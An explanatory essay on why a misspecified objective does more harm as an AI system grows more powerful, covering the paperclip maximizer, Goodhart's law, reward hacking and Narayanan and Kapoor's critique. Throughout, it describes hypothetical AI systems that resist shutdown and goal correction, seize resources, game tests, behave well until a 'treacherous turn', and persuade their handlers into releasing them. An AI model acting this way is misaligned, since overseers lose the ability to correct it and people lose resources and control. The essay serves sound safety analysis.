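# How the harm from a misunderstood goal grows with the power of the AI acting on it

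## The claim, and what counts as a small error

An AI system pursues the objective that people give it, which can differ from what they want. A long-standing claim in AI safety holds that the harm from such a difference depends less on how small the mistake looks than on how much the system can change. If so, superintelligent systems, which would outperform human experts at virtually every intellectual task, make the worst possible outcome worse. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made the point before the field existed, in a December 1959 lecture that the journal *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt with a stock of bottles that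 nobody would buy before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The trouble in that factory comes from a difference between two things the owner would probably have called the same, not from a breakdown. His *intended goal*, meaning what he actually wants from the factory, including whatever he never thought to say, is a business that makes money. The *stated objective*, or *proxy*, is the score the factory works towards, in this case the number of bottles. A difference between the two is a *specification error*. This one looks harmless because, as long as bottles sell, both goals call for the same work.

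Suppose, using invented numbers, that demand collapses and the owner takes 180 days to notice. A plant that makes 1,000 bottles a day leaves him with 180,000 unwanted bottles, while one that makes a million a day leaves him with 180 million, even though he gave the same order and took just as long to notice. To limit the damage to 180,000 bottles, the owner of the larger plant would have to notice in a little over four hours.

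Output per day is a crude measure of power, so it helps to distinguish capability from reach. A system's *capability* is how well it finds and carries out plans that achieve its objective. Its *reach* is the set of outcomes it can bring about, given its capability, access and speed. The million-bottle plant has far more reach than the small one but no more capability.

### Access, search and speed

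Suppose the owner of the small plant connects its control program to the firm's bank account. The program can now buy sand, rent warehouses and borrow against the building to make more bottles, so the owner can lose things that a program controlling only a conveyor belt could not have affected. Wider access increases the possible harm even if the program is no more capable, as when an AI agent deleted a company's database in 2026. But access and capability tend to rise together. *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that people use more capable AIs more and give them more freedom to act because they benefit from doing so.

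Better search can cause harms that no weaker system would have produced, while a faster production line only gives its owner more of a harm he already knows. A weak program can only run the line faster, but a stronger one compares thousands of designs and finds that a bottle the size of a thimble still counts as a bottle. *Optimization pressure* is the term for how hard a system searches for outcomes that score well on its objective. In his essay *Why Agent Foundations?*, alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates its effect with an old story in which Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails it made and within a few years got tiny, useless ones. When they tried to fix this by rewarding weight instead, they got lumps of steel.

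Speed was Wiener's chief worry. He argued that machines can escape human control without surpassing human intelligence, because they may finish a task long before anyone understands how they performed it. A working off switch is not enough, since somebody has to know when to press it. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if his brakes work. Wiener compared the overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand up, even if his muscles and motor nerves are sound, because he gets no signals from his muscles and tendons about his position. The bottle manufacturer is in much the same condition, since he could have halted the line on any afternoon for six months but did not know that he should.

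Wiener's other example is nuclear war, in which he thought learning machines would probably one day program the pushing of the button. Enough real nuclear wars to train such a machine would probably wipe out humanity first, so its designers would have to use a war game with rules for victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may settle on a policy that wins on points but gives up everything else, including national survival. An owner who notices unsold bottles piling up can stop at 5,000, but a nuclear exchange would happen too fast for anyone to look at a partial result and reconsider.

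In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener attributed the difference to feedback. People mostly get what they want in stages, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back when it disappoints. If designers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has reached its final goal, people lose the chance to turn back. He thought "failsafe" devices, which make a failure take a harmless form, offered little protection because engineers can only design them against dangers that somebody has already recognised. The book also comes closer than his other work to the claim as people now make it. He argued that a partial view of human purpose had done little damage in the past because people lacked the technical means to act on it fully: "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly."

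Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers-playing program, rejected this in *Science* in September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. This is a fair reply to stories about rebellious machines, but it has little force against the bottle factory example, because there the machine does follow the programmer's intentions as specified, and that specification ruins the owner.

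### How bad a bad outcome is

A surplus of 5,000 bottles is a nuisance, and bankruptcy is a disaster, at least for the owner. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale for such comparisons. Its upper mark is the *baseline value*, which is how well things would go, by the designer's preferences, if nobody deployed the system. Any lower value counts as harm, even if a robot has only knocked over a vase, so the scale needs a second mark to separate minor harm from catastrophe. This is the *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. Formally, it is the expected value of a random sequence of states that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and has the shortest possible description. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, such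 a sequence might be a world of randomly chosen blocks, with every park and building gone.

Write V∅ for the baseline value and V⊥ for the orthogonal value. For any number η between 0 and 1, a system's performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

At η = 1, the system has undone the whole benefit of what people had built and would have gone on building. Marklund and colleagues calculate a baseline of about 7.8 and an orthogonal value of 0 for a toy world, a 48-by-48 grid, so a performance of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

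They do not set the lower mark at the worst attainable value, because only a knowledgeable and *malicious* agent would bring that about. Their Minecraft designer has a phobia of spiders, so the worst possible city for this person is one in which every structure resembles a giant spider. Randomly placed blocks would almost never form such a city. The bottle factory's goal is not to ruin anyone either. For a mistaken objective, the *worst case* that matters is the most harmful outcome that the system can bring about and the objective does not rule out. That outcome can be catastrophic on the scale above and still be far better than what an equally capable enemy would do.

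### Two measures of the same error

People usually call a specification error small because of how it looks. It may look small in the instruction, where adding three words ("while they sell") would have saved the bottle manufacturer. Wiener's favourite case was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. They had left out one condition that hardly anyone would have thought to include. An error may also look small in familiar cases, because the stated objective and the intended goal match, or nearly match, in everything anyone has seen happen.

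The other way to measure an error is to find the largest gap, across all outcomes the system can reach, between the value the stated objective assigns to an outcome and the value people place on it. Suppose, with new figures, that the market buys up to 1,000 bottles a day at a profit of ten cents each, and that every further bottle costs the owner twenty cents to make and store. The program's objective assigns ten cents to every bottle, sold or not.

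| Bottles made per day | Value on the program's count | Value to the owner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 2,000 | $200 | −$100 | $300 |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | −$199,700 | $299,700 |

The owner of a plant that has never made more than 1,000 bottles a day would find no error in his records, however carefully he checked them. If the plant cannot make more than that, there is no error to find. But if the same program, with the same instruction, ran a plant that could make a million bottles a day, the gap could reach $299,700 a day.

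The second measure has a property that the first lacks, which Wentworth pointed out in a comment under *Why Agent Foundations?*. Let U(x) be the real value of an outcome x and P(x) its value on the proxy, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e for any outcome within reach. Let a be the outcome that is really best, and b the one that scores highest on the proxy, which a perfect optimizer will choose. Then

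U(b) ≥ P(b) − e ≥ P(a) − e ≥ U(a) − 2e.

The outer steps use the limit on the gap, and the middle step holds because no outcome scores higher than b. A perfect optimizer of the wrong objective therefore falls at most 2e short of the best possible result. This bound does not depend on the optimizer's skill or the number of outcomes. For example, if a factory's accounts misstate the year's profit by at most $10,000 whatever the factory does, a superintelligent AI that maximizes the reported profit costs the owner at most $20,000.

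The claim that small errors become disasters when a powerful AI acts on them is therefore false for errors that are small everywhere. It can be true only of errors that are small in the cases people checked and large in others. Power matters because it lets an AI reach more of the unchecked cases. The larger plant reaches the bottom row of the table, where the owner has no records, and the paperclip maker in a well-known thought experiment goes further, turning everything it can into paperclips. Wentworth describes the difficulty as one of generalization, not approximation.

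The philosopher Neth draws the same distinction in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He calls a proxy "locally valid" if, in some neighbourhood of the starting point, raising the proxy also raises true value. He thinks a careful designer can hope for local validity, but that it gives no assurance about what happens further from the starting point. He thinks AI makes the problem worse because developers often train AI systems under heavy optimization pressure, which makes a proxy more likely to fail, and may deploy a single system across the planet, which makes each failure more harmful.

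### Why strong optimization finds the gap

A large gap somewhere within reach does not guarantee harm. The 2e result is an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss may be far smaller. In the bottom row of the table, the bound would be $599,400 a day, while the owner's loss against his best day is $199,800. The direction of the error also matters. If the proxy undervalues a terrible outcome, the optimizer is even less likely to choose it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a study of how language models learn from imperfect rewards, identifies the dangerous errors as those that make a bad output score higher on the proxy than the truly best output. A bad output with a middling score can do milder damage by stalling training near it for a while.

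An optimizer picks the outcomes that score highest on its proxy rather than sampling outcomes at random. An outcome can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it. Even a proxy that is right on average in familiar situations overrates some outcomes, and maximizing the proxy favors those outcomes. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this effect *Goodhart's Curse*.

The name comes from *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam marks track knowledge fairly well when students just study, but less well once the stakes are high enough for some of them to cheat.

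Whether optimization pressure only wastes effort or does harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. The result depends on the tails of G and ξ, meaning how often each takes extreme values. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, then among the very highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse outcome. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization stays useful when the goal has the heavier tail. As the discrepancy's tail grows heavier, the correlation between measure and goal at the top falls towards zero, where further optimization achieves nothing, and then turns negative, so that further optimization makes the outcome worse. If the discrepancy never exceeds e, it has no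 tail past e, and the 2e limit applies.

In an early attempt to count how often optimizing a proxy ends up reducing the true reward, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated small artificial environments (grids, trees and random networks of states). For each environment, they drew a true reward and a series of increasingly distant proxies, then optimized the proxies harder and harder. The true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. The environments had at most a few hundred states and the rewards were drawn at random, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often this would happen with a language model or a factory. The result does show that a wrong objective and a strong optimizer do not always make the true reward fall. Karwowski and colleagues also point out that a reward function can be accurate on its training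 data and still lead to bad behaviour, because optimization moves the system away from those data.

*Reward hacking* occurs when a system scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the intended goal. For example, a language model might pass a set of tests by hard-coding the expected answers instead of solving the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the "proxy gap" of an output as its true reward minus its proxy reward. It defines hacking as optimization that systematically shifts a model towards outputs that maximize the proxy while the true reward declines. Goodhart's law covers the common case in which the proxy worked well at first.

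The literature is not always clear about which measure of size it uses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) warns that agents can exploit "even small imperfections in the reward specification". By the 2e argument, such imperfections can cause a serious loss only if they look small but make the reward wrong by a large amount.

We also need a way to find out what e is in practice, and a reader of Wentworth's essay raised a closely related problem. Wentworth had used the example of secure electronic equipment, whose designers want the radio signal it leaks to carry no information about what goes on inside. The reader objected that no finite set of measurements can establish this, because several different machines could have produced the same record of inputs and outputs and would behave differently afterwards. The same objection applies to objectives,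 since tests measure the gap only in the cases tested. Another reader replied that engineers routinely set limits on errors without testing every case, because they know how the equipment works. For example, a thick enough lead wall will bring the leak within tolerance, whatever the signal. But he granted that nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent of that wall against the optimization pressure that a superhuman system would apply.

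## The paperclip maker and the Golem Genie: the argument for superintelligent systems

A superintelligence is the extreme case of a system that can reach outcomes nobody has checked. The best-known description of one comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake in an AI's goal system and so build a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns all of Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have this much power because it would plan better than people and quickly develop technologies they can only foresee, such as molecular manufacturing and weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. He thought the step from roughly human-level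 AI to superintelligence might take days.

Bostrom called the programmers' mistake a big one. In his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, he argued that a minor error could be enough, according to a post that year by the philosopher John Danaher for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The 2003 paper still recommended building superintelligence, with great care and as soon as possible, because Bostrom expected somebody to build it sooner or later if it was feasible, and he thought it could help against other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

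In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm use a story about a genie to try to show that even a more sensible goal than making paperclips might not be safe. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the story, an unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone puts to it. They called it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as its master tells it, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper.

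The genie is dangerous because it combines "superpower", the ability to achieve its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected, with "literalness", the tendency to follow rules as stated, without the common sense that people use to fill in the gaps. If you give it hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that pleasure is what matters, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible. If you ask it to minimize suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If you ask it to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it may rewire people's brains until they want only to lie quietly on the ground, because that is easier than building a world that suits their current desires.

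Philosophers have defended versions of all these theories, so the genie's owner need not have been careless. Muehlhauser and Helm would not trust any theory from more than two thousand years of moral philosophy to a literal and all-powerful genie. But the story assumes that the genie is unstoppable and that nobody can revise its instructions. It supports the claim that a short statement of human values will leave something out, but it cannot show that anyone will build a machine with the genie's power, or that such a machine would read its instructions so literally, which is a separate dispute.

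### Four premises

The argument behind the two stories has four premises.

1. The stated objective omits something people value.
2. The system searches very widely for ways to achieve that objective.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with most objectives.
4. People cannot undo the result.

If a goal omits something we care about, a bad outcome can score well, and a wider search makes the system more likely to find that outcome, though the harm may still be small. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, connected omissions with wide searches in a 1984 passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, warning that the wider the range of methods we leave to a servant, "the more we expose ourselves to accidents and incidents."

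Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paperclip AI runs a workshop with ten tonnes of wire and that each clip weighs a gram. If the AI uses only that wire, it can make ten million clips and waste at most ten tonnes of wire. An AI that obtains its own materials has no such limit. Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so an AI that could use all of it would have about 6 × 10²⁰ times as much material while following the same instruction.

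The harm therefore goes from "bad" to "unbounded" because of the premise about resources, under which the system increases its own reach as part of doing its job. Without that premise, people decide in advance how much the system can affect. "Unbounded" here means that no person limits the damage, though physics still does. In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), the expansion continues until the accelerating growth of the universe carries the remaining matter out of reach.

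The premise that people cannot undo the result determines how long the harm lasts. Wiener's bottle manufacturer could stop the line once he understood what was happening, but the paperclip maker's owner may understand and still be unable to stop the machine. This follows partly from the premise about resources and shutdown, because a system that has gathered enough power to prevent interference can also prevent correction.

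### Why paperclips would require a planet

Bostrom gave the premise about resources and shutdown its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, building on earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. It holds that certain intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one, because a paperclip maker has to exist to keep making paperclips. Keeping its present goal is another, because it would make fewer paperclips if its programmers gave it a different goal. Bostrom also lists greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. People are in danger because the system could use both the matter they are made of and the matter they depend on. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also count instrumental convergence among the reasons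 to expect AI systems to seek power and self-preservation.

A short piece of mathematics shows why resources are useful so generally. Write V(π) for the expected score of a plan π on the system's objective. Let Π₁ be the plans available now and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that

max V(π) over Π₂ ≥ max V(π) over Π₁,

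provided that the old plans keep their values and the new ones cost nothing to obtain. Extra options cannot make the best available plan worse, because the system can ignore them. But the two sides may be equal. A program that has to print one page gains nothing from a second printer. Acquiring resources in practice also takes time and may provoke resistance, and either can make it a bad plan.

The same caution applies to shutdown. A system has a reason to keep running only if it expects a better score from running than from stopping. Sienicki and Sienicki list cases in which it would not: the task is finished, another system is ready to take over, or the objective itself favours accepting an authorised interruption. They add that even when a system in an idealised model has a reason to act, a trained system may not recognise that reason or act on it. A system trained with rewards will not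 necessarily pursue reward when people use it.

Bostrom argued in a footnote that even an AI asked to make only 32 paperclips could have a use for a planet's resources. Once it has made the 32, it can still check that it counted correctly and that each clip meets the specification. Suppose it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million, and another check would halve this. The check would raise its probability of success by only 0.0000005, but a system that maximizes expected success will check again if its objective doesn't penalize checking and no other action would raise that probability more. It can then use more resources to build better instruments, and repeat the process without end.

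In his book, Bostrom made the same argument about an AI told to make a million paperclips. Danaher considered the obvious repair of letting the AI stop once it is, say, 95% sure of success. Bostrom answered that nothing guarantees it would reach 95% by a method people would find reasonable. To Danaher, Bostrom seemed to regard the risk as significant however far-fetched the possibilities became, and Danaher could not say what standard of plausibility to apply to a machine nobody has built.

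The footnote's argument about 32 paperclips holds only if the AI loses nothing relevant by using extra resources. If the objective subtracted even a small amount for each kilogram of material, the AI would stop checking once the gain from further checking fell below that penalty. But the designers would have to think of the penalty and set it correctly, which is part of the same difficulty of writing down everything that matters.

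Bostrom also names situations in which an agent would not benefit from unlimited expansion. An agent without easy ways to gather resources and turn them into something useful may use up more in the effort than it gains. An agent surrounded by others of similar power may find that they have already taken what it could use, and Bostrom says we do not fully understand how such agents would behave towards each other. So the argument is strongest for a single superintelligence with no serious rival. Danaher accordingly lists, as a separate premise of the 2014 book, that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence.

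### How a flaw can pass every test

A passage from *Superintelligence*, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* (2014), describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only in roughly the way its programmers intended, so it gives helpful answers, has a delightful personality and earns money. The sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI becomes more capable, until it is intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably.

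The goal has the same flaw however capable the system is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the objective gives helpful answers a score of 60, a thriving business 90 and the electrodes 100. A system that can only answer questions gives helpful answers, and a more capable one builds the business. Up to that point, the sponsor's satisfaction rises with the system's ability. The next improvement makes the electrodes possible, and the system chooses them because they now have the highest score it can reach, as the business did before.

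Bostrom called it a *treacherous turn* when an AI system cooperates while it is weak but becomes dangerous once it is strong. He expected the evidence before such a turn to be reassuring. In his account, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, and investigators find that the AI systems made errors of judgment. Engineers build smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude, on good statistical evidence, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. It behaves better the more intelligent they make it, so they let it out, and the treacherous turn follows.

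Deception is one way this can happen. A system may behave well during tests because bad behaviour would lead its programmers to shut it down or change its goal. In principle, testers could detect the deception by looking inside the system for signs of a hidden plan. But the sponsor's AI could behave well without hiding anything, because it has no such plan until it thinks of the electrodes. To foresee the danger, testers would have to examine its goal and work out what a more intelligent system would do with it.

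Forbidding bad plans one at a time may not work either. Danaher retells an example in which programmers ask an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. When the programmers forbid direct interference with those muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Danaher also quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with a telephone number: dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect you to somebody who is 90% similar to the person you wanted. This shows that an error can be small by one measure and total by another, but not that human values are like telephone numbers. A cook who gets nine out of ten ingredients right often still makes an edible dinner. Which comparison fits depends on what is missing and what the system can do about it.

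Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI restated the problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a single transition. The book's online resources, which a reader quoted in the discussion of the LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, divide the history of AI into "Before" and "After". Developers have to align an AI, or give it goals compatible with human interests, Before it is capable enough to kill them or resist the attempt. That alignment, tested only before the AI was dangerous, must then hold After, when a superintelligence could kill them if it preferred to.

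The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings a larger reward, but the top one, which nobody can see, explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a threshold, and that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the successes. The reader who quoted the online resources granted that there might be a warning, since an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful rivals later. But this reader thought an AI that could take over with 95% confidence would still be in a significantly new situation.

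The threshold would still exist if AIs approached it slowly. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, argues that the book's case does not depend on a sudden jump in intelligence, and that its illustrative scenario deliberately uses AIs that cannot improve themselves much until after humanity has lost control. This makes the case harder to dismiss but also harder to test, because if a good record Before is little evidence about After, no number of safe years could count heavily against it. Support for it has to come from its premises, and critics have mostly attacked the one about resources.

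### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known criticism in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They think the word "intelligence" has confused the debate and that the important quantity is *power*, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, a meaning close to that of "reach". Modern people are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate.

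Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism separates two steps. More capable AI systems may first gain more power, and that power may then lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and hope to align systems that are already powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep very capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

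They have ordinary engineering measures in mind. Designers can give a system access only to the data and tools its task requires, a rule security engineers call least privilege. They can also make its actions reversible and add circuit breakers that halt it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Auditors can inspect it before and during use. If these measures work, the paperclip maker has ten tonnes of wire and no way to order more, and the harm from its flawed objective stays small however intelligent it is.

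Defenders of the original argument reply that a capable system may obtain power nobody granted it. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able to communicate only through text, might persuade its handlers to let it out. He cited Yudkowsky's 2002 AI-box experiment as "preliminary experimental evidence". A person played the AI in that experiment, so it shows at most that one person can talk another into opening the box.

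Narayanan and Kapoor deny that persuasion would give an AI this much leverage. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they discounted experiments in which subjects had little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. They also think it isn't useful to describe an AI as more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. A guard with a good AI assistant is harder to persuade than the lone guard in Bostrom's example. But persuasion is only one way an AI could escape. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to devise plans that do not readily occur to people, possibly using physical phenomena nobody has yet discovered, and least privilege blocks only the routes that somebody has thought to close.

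People may also hand over the power because, as Redwood Research said, they benefit from doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI systems carry out larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", but expect the added risk to act as a natural check. They accept that this check could fail if competition rewards recklessness, or if one company becomes so large that its mistake harms everyone before it goes out of business. One of their examples is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic loss of data. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

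How long such checks could work depends on how fast AI improves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will disprove claims about what AI cannot do. If so, institutions would have to decide how much power to grant systems that change faster than anyone can assess them. On Narayanan and Kapoor's slower timetable, institutions could learn from experience.

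### Whether errors show themselves early

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people would stop the paperclip maker long before it became dangerous, because organisations do not give a system control of anything important until it has performed reliably where less is at stake. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than give it control of a factory.

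This is nearly the same sequence of events as in Bostrom's story about trucks and drones. In both, a system starts with small tasks, and people correct its mistakes and give it more to do as it proves itself. Bostrom's story ends in disaster because the last error never appears earlier in a less harmful form. The shopping robot's flaw does appear early, when the robot steals paperclips, which is a nuisance, and anyone watching can see what is wrong with it. The sponsor's AI gives no such warning, because it provides excellent service until brain electrodes become a better option.

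Gradual deployment protects people against errors that show up early and in a recognisable form. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that this can work is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputedly cautious safety culture, also leads in safety outcomes. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety was part of the reason Cruise and Uber fell behind. However, car crashes are highly visible errors, because each happens at a known place and time and involves a car whose manufacturer can be identified.

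Narayanan and Kapoor themselves raise a less comforting case, the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Critics have blamed these systems for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm they cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Companies deployed them to enormous numbers of people without first settling the question. If there was an error in these systems, which are not superintelligent, gradual deployment did not expose it while the harm was still small, because nobody could tell which harms it had caused.

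Researchers have already observed some deceptive behaviour in leading AI models, but the two sides interpret it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem and point out that testers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it. Bostrom would expect a superintelligence to beat such tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because it is not yet known whether the danger is real, and they do not claim that it is certainly small. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth because they could not yet tell whether it was on course to do so, and better measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the paperclip argument's assumptions hold for the systems people build.

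### An incomplete objective can be safe

The premise that an objective omits something people value is easy to grant, perhaps too easy. Every instruction leaves things out, and most do no harm. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point in their October 2026 study of how AI could contribute to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Let G_H(π) be the value of a plan π by human standards and G_S(π) its value on the stated objective. Suppose that

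G_S(π) = aG_H(π) + b, with a > 0,

where a and b are the same for every plan. The two scores may differ for every plan, yet they rank the plans identically, so the system chooses what people would have chosen. A paperclip factory whose objective leaves out the rent is an example. As long as the rent is the same whatever the factory does, b is simply the rent, and the omission makes no difference to any decision.

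An omission becomes dangerous when it changes which plan comes out on top. Sienicki and Sienicki state the test as

argmax G_S(π) ⊄ Π_H,

where Π_H is the set of plans that people would find acceptable. In words, at least one of the plans that score highest on the stated objective is unacceptable. Even this identifies a possible defect and does not predict a disaster, since the system may choose another plan with the same score, or its permissions may prevent it from carrying out the bad one.

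The test applies to both an objective and the plans available for pursuing it, so the same instruction can pass in a small bottle plant and fail in a large one. Instrumental convergence matters here because a system that gathers resources can carry out more plans, and its designers may have run the test on far fewer.

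## The dopamine-drip nanny: would a highly capable system misunderstand at all?

A flawed objective leads to a bad plan only if the system follows the objective as written. The Golem Genie does, but some critics doubt that a highly intelligent machine would. Their argument often uses an example that the psychologist Gary Marcus gave in the *New Yorker* in 2012. An all-powerful computer, programmed to maximize human pleasure, might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward. The critics argue that nobody who asks for happiness means this, and that a machine intelligent enough to do it to eight billion people against their will would surely know that.

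Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that the story contradicts itself. Its machine is intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet it believes that kindness to people might require violence against them. Most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone's brain, and Loosemore saw no reason to call a machine superintelligent for proposing the same thing. He also argued, in an earlier version, that a machine this confused would get other things wrong too, such as which end of a weapon to point at its enemies, and so would never have become powerful.

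Loosemore traced the contradiction to an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which a machine that has reached a conclusion cannot consider that its reasoning may be wrong. A superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts fit the world loosely, that its probabilities contain errors and that it had to cut its searches short. Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that a design error produced the drip plan. The scenario holds only if the nanny answers "I don't care", and he thought no coherent system could give that answer while knowing how fallible it was.

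Loosemore also blamed the kind of machine the story assumes, one with explicit goal statements and a formula that scores every state of the world. He preferred a design in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so that no single statement of the goal decides everything. Nobody had built a machine of the first kind with human-level intelligence, he pointed out, while about seven billion people were working examples of the second. He expected a machine of the first kind to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, his version for the web forum LessWrong, claims only that it would become "(probably) safer".

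The argument is weakest in the step from fallible reasoning to a mistaken goal. A nanny that doubts its own reasoning has grounds to check whether the drips will really raise pleasure. It can learn what the programmers want from their protest, but this matters to it only if its objective refers to their wishes. Loosemore proposed adding code to check the machine's plans against its programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had suggested something similar, but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. This is a good answer if the designers succeed in making the machine treat consultation as a rule it must obey rather than as another score to raise.

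Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related objection in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* in 2022. She thinks most discussions imagine a machine that surpasses people at every cognitive task but still lacks common sense and waits for somebody to give it a goal. She argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests intelligence can work this way. Human intelligence, in her view, is tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a particular culture, so she expects that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through its own social upbringing. Loosemore says the nanny would notice its mistake, but Mitchell doubts that anyone could build the nanny. Even if she is right, a machine that develops its own goals, as a child does, may not develop the ones its makers hoped for.

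### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered the earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He accepted that a superintelligence would understand a wish, probably better than the person making it, but argued that a system's knowledge of what people want is separate from the goals it pursues. An estate agent on commission may know that a client wants a dry cellar and still steer him towards a damp house that earns a higher fee. Changing the fee might change the agent's behaviour, but explaining the client's wishes again would not.

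Bensinger also argued that programmers have to write the objective early, for a "seed" system too simple to understand human values, when they do not fully understand those values themselves. By the time the seed has improved itself into a superintelligence that could describe human values perfectly, it judges every proposed change, including a change of objective, by the objective it already has. Bensinger replied that the problem remains even if the seed is told to adopt the values its makers really meant once it can work them out. Somebody has to program that instruction too, with criteria for what counts as "really meant", and an error in the criteria would survive into the finished system.

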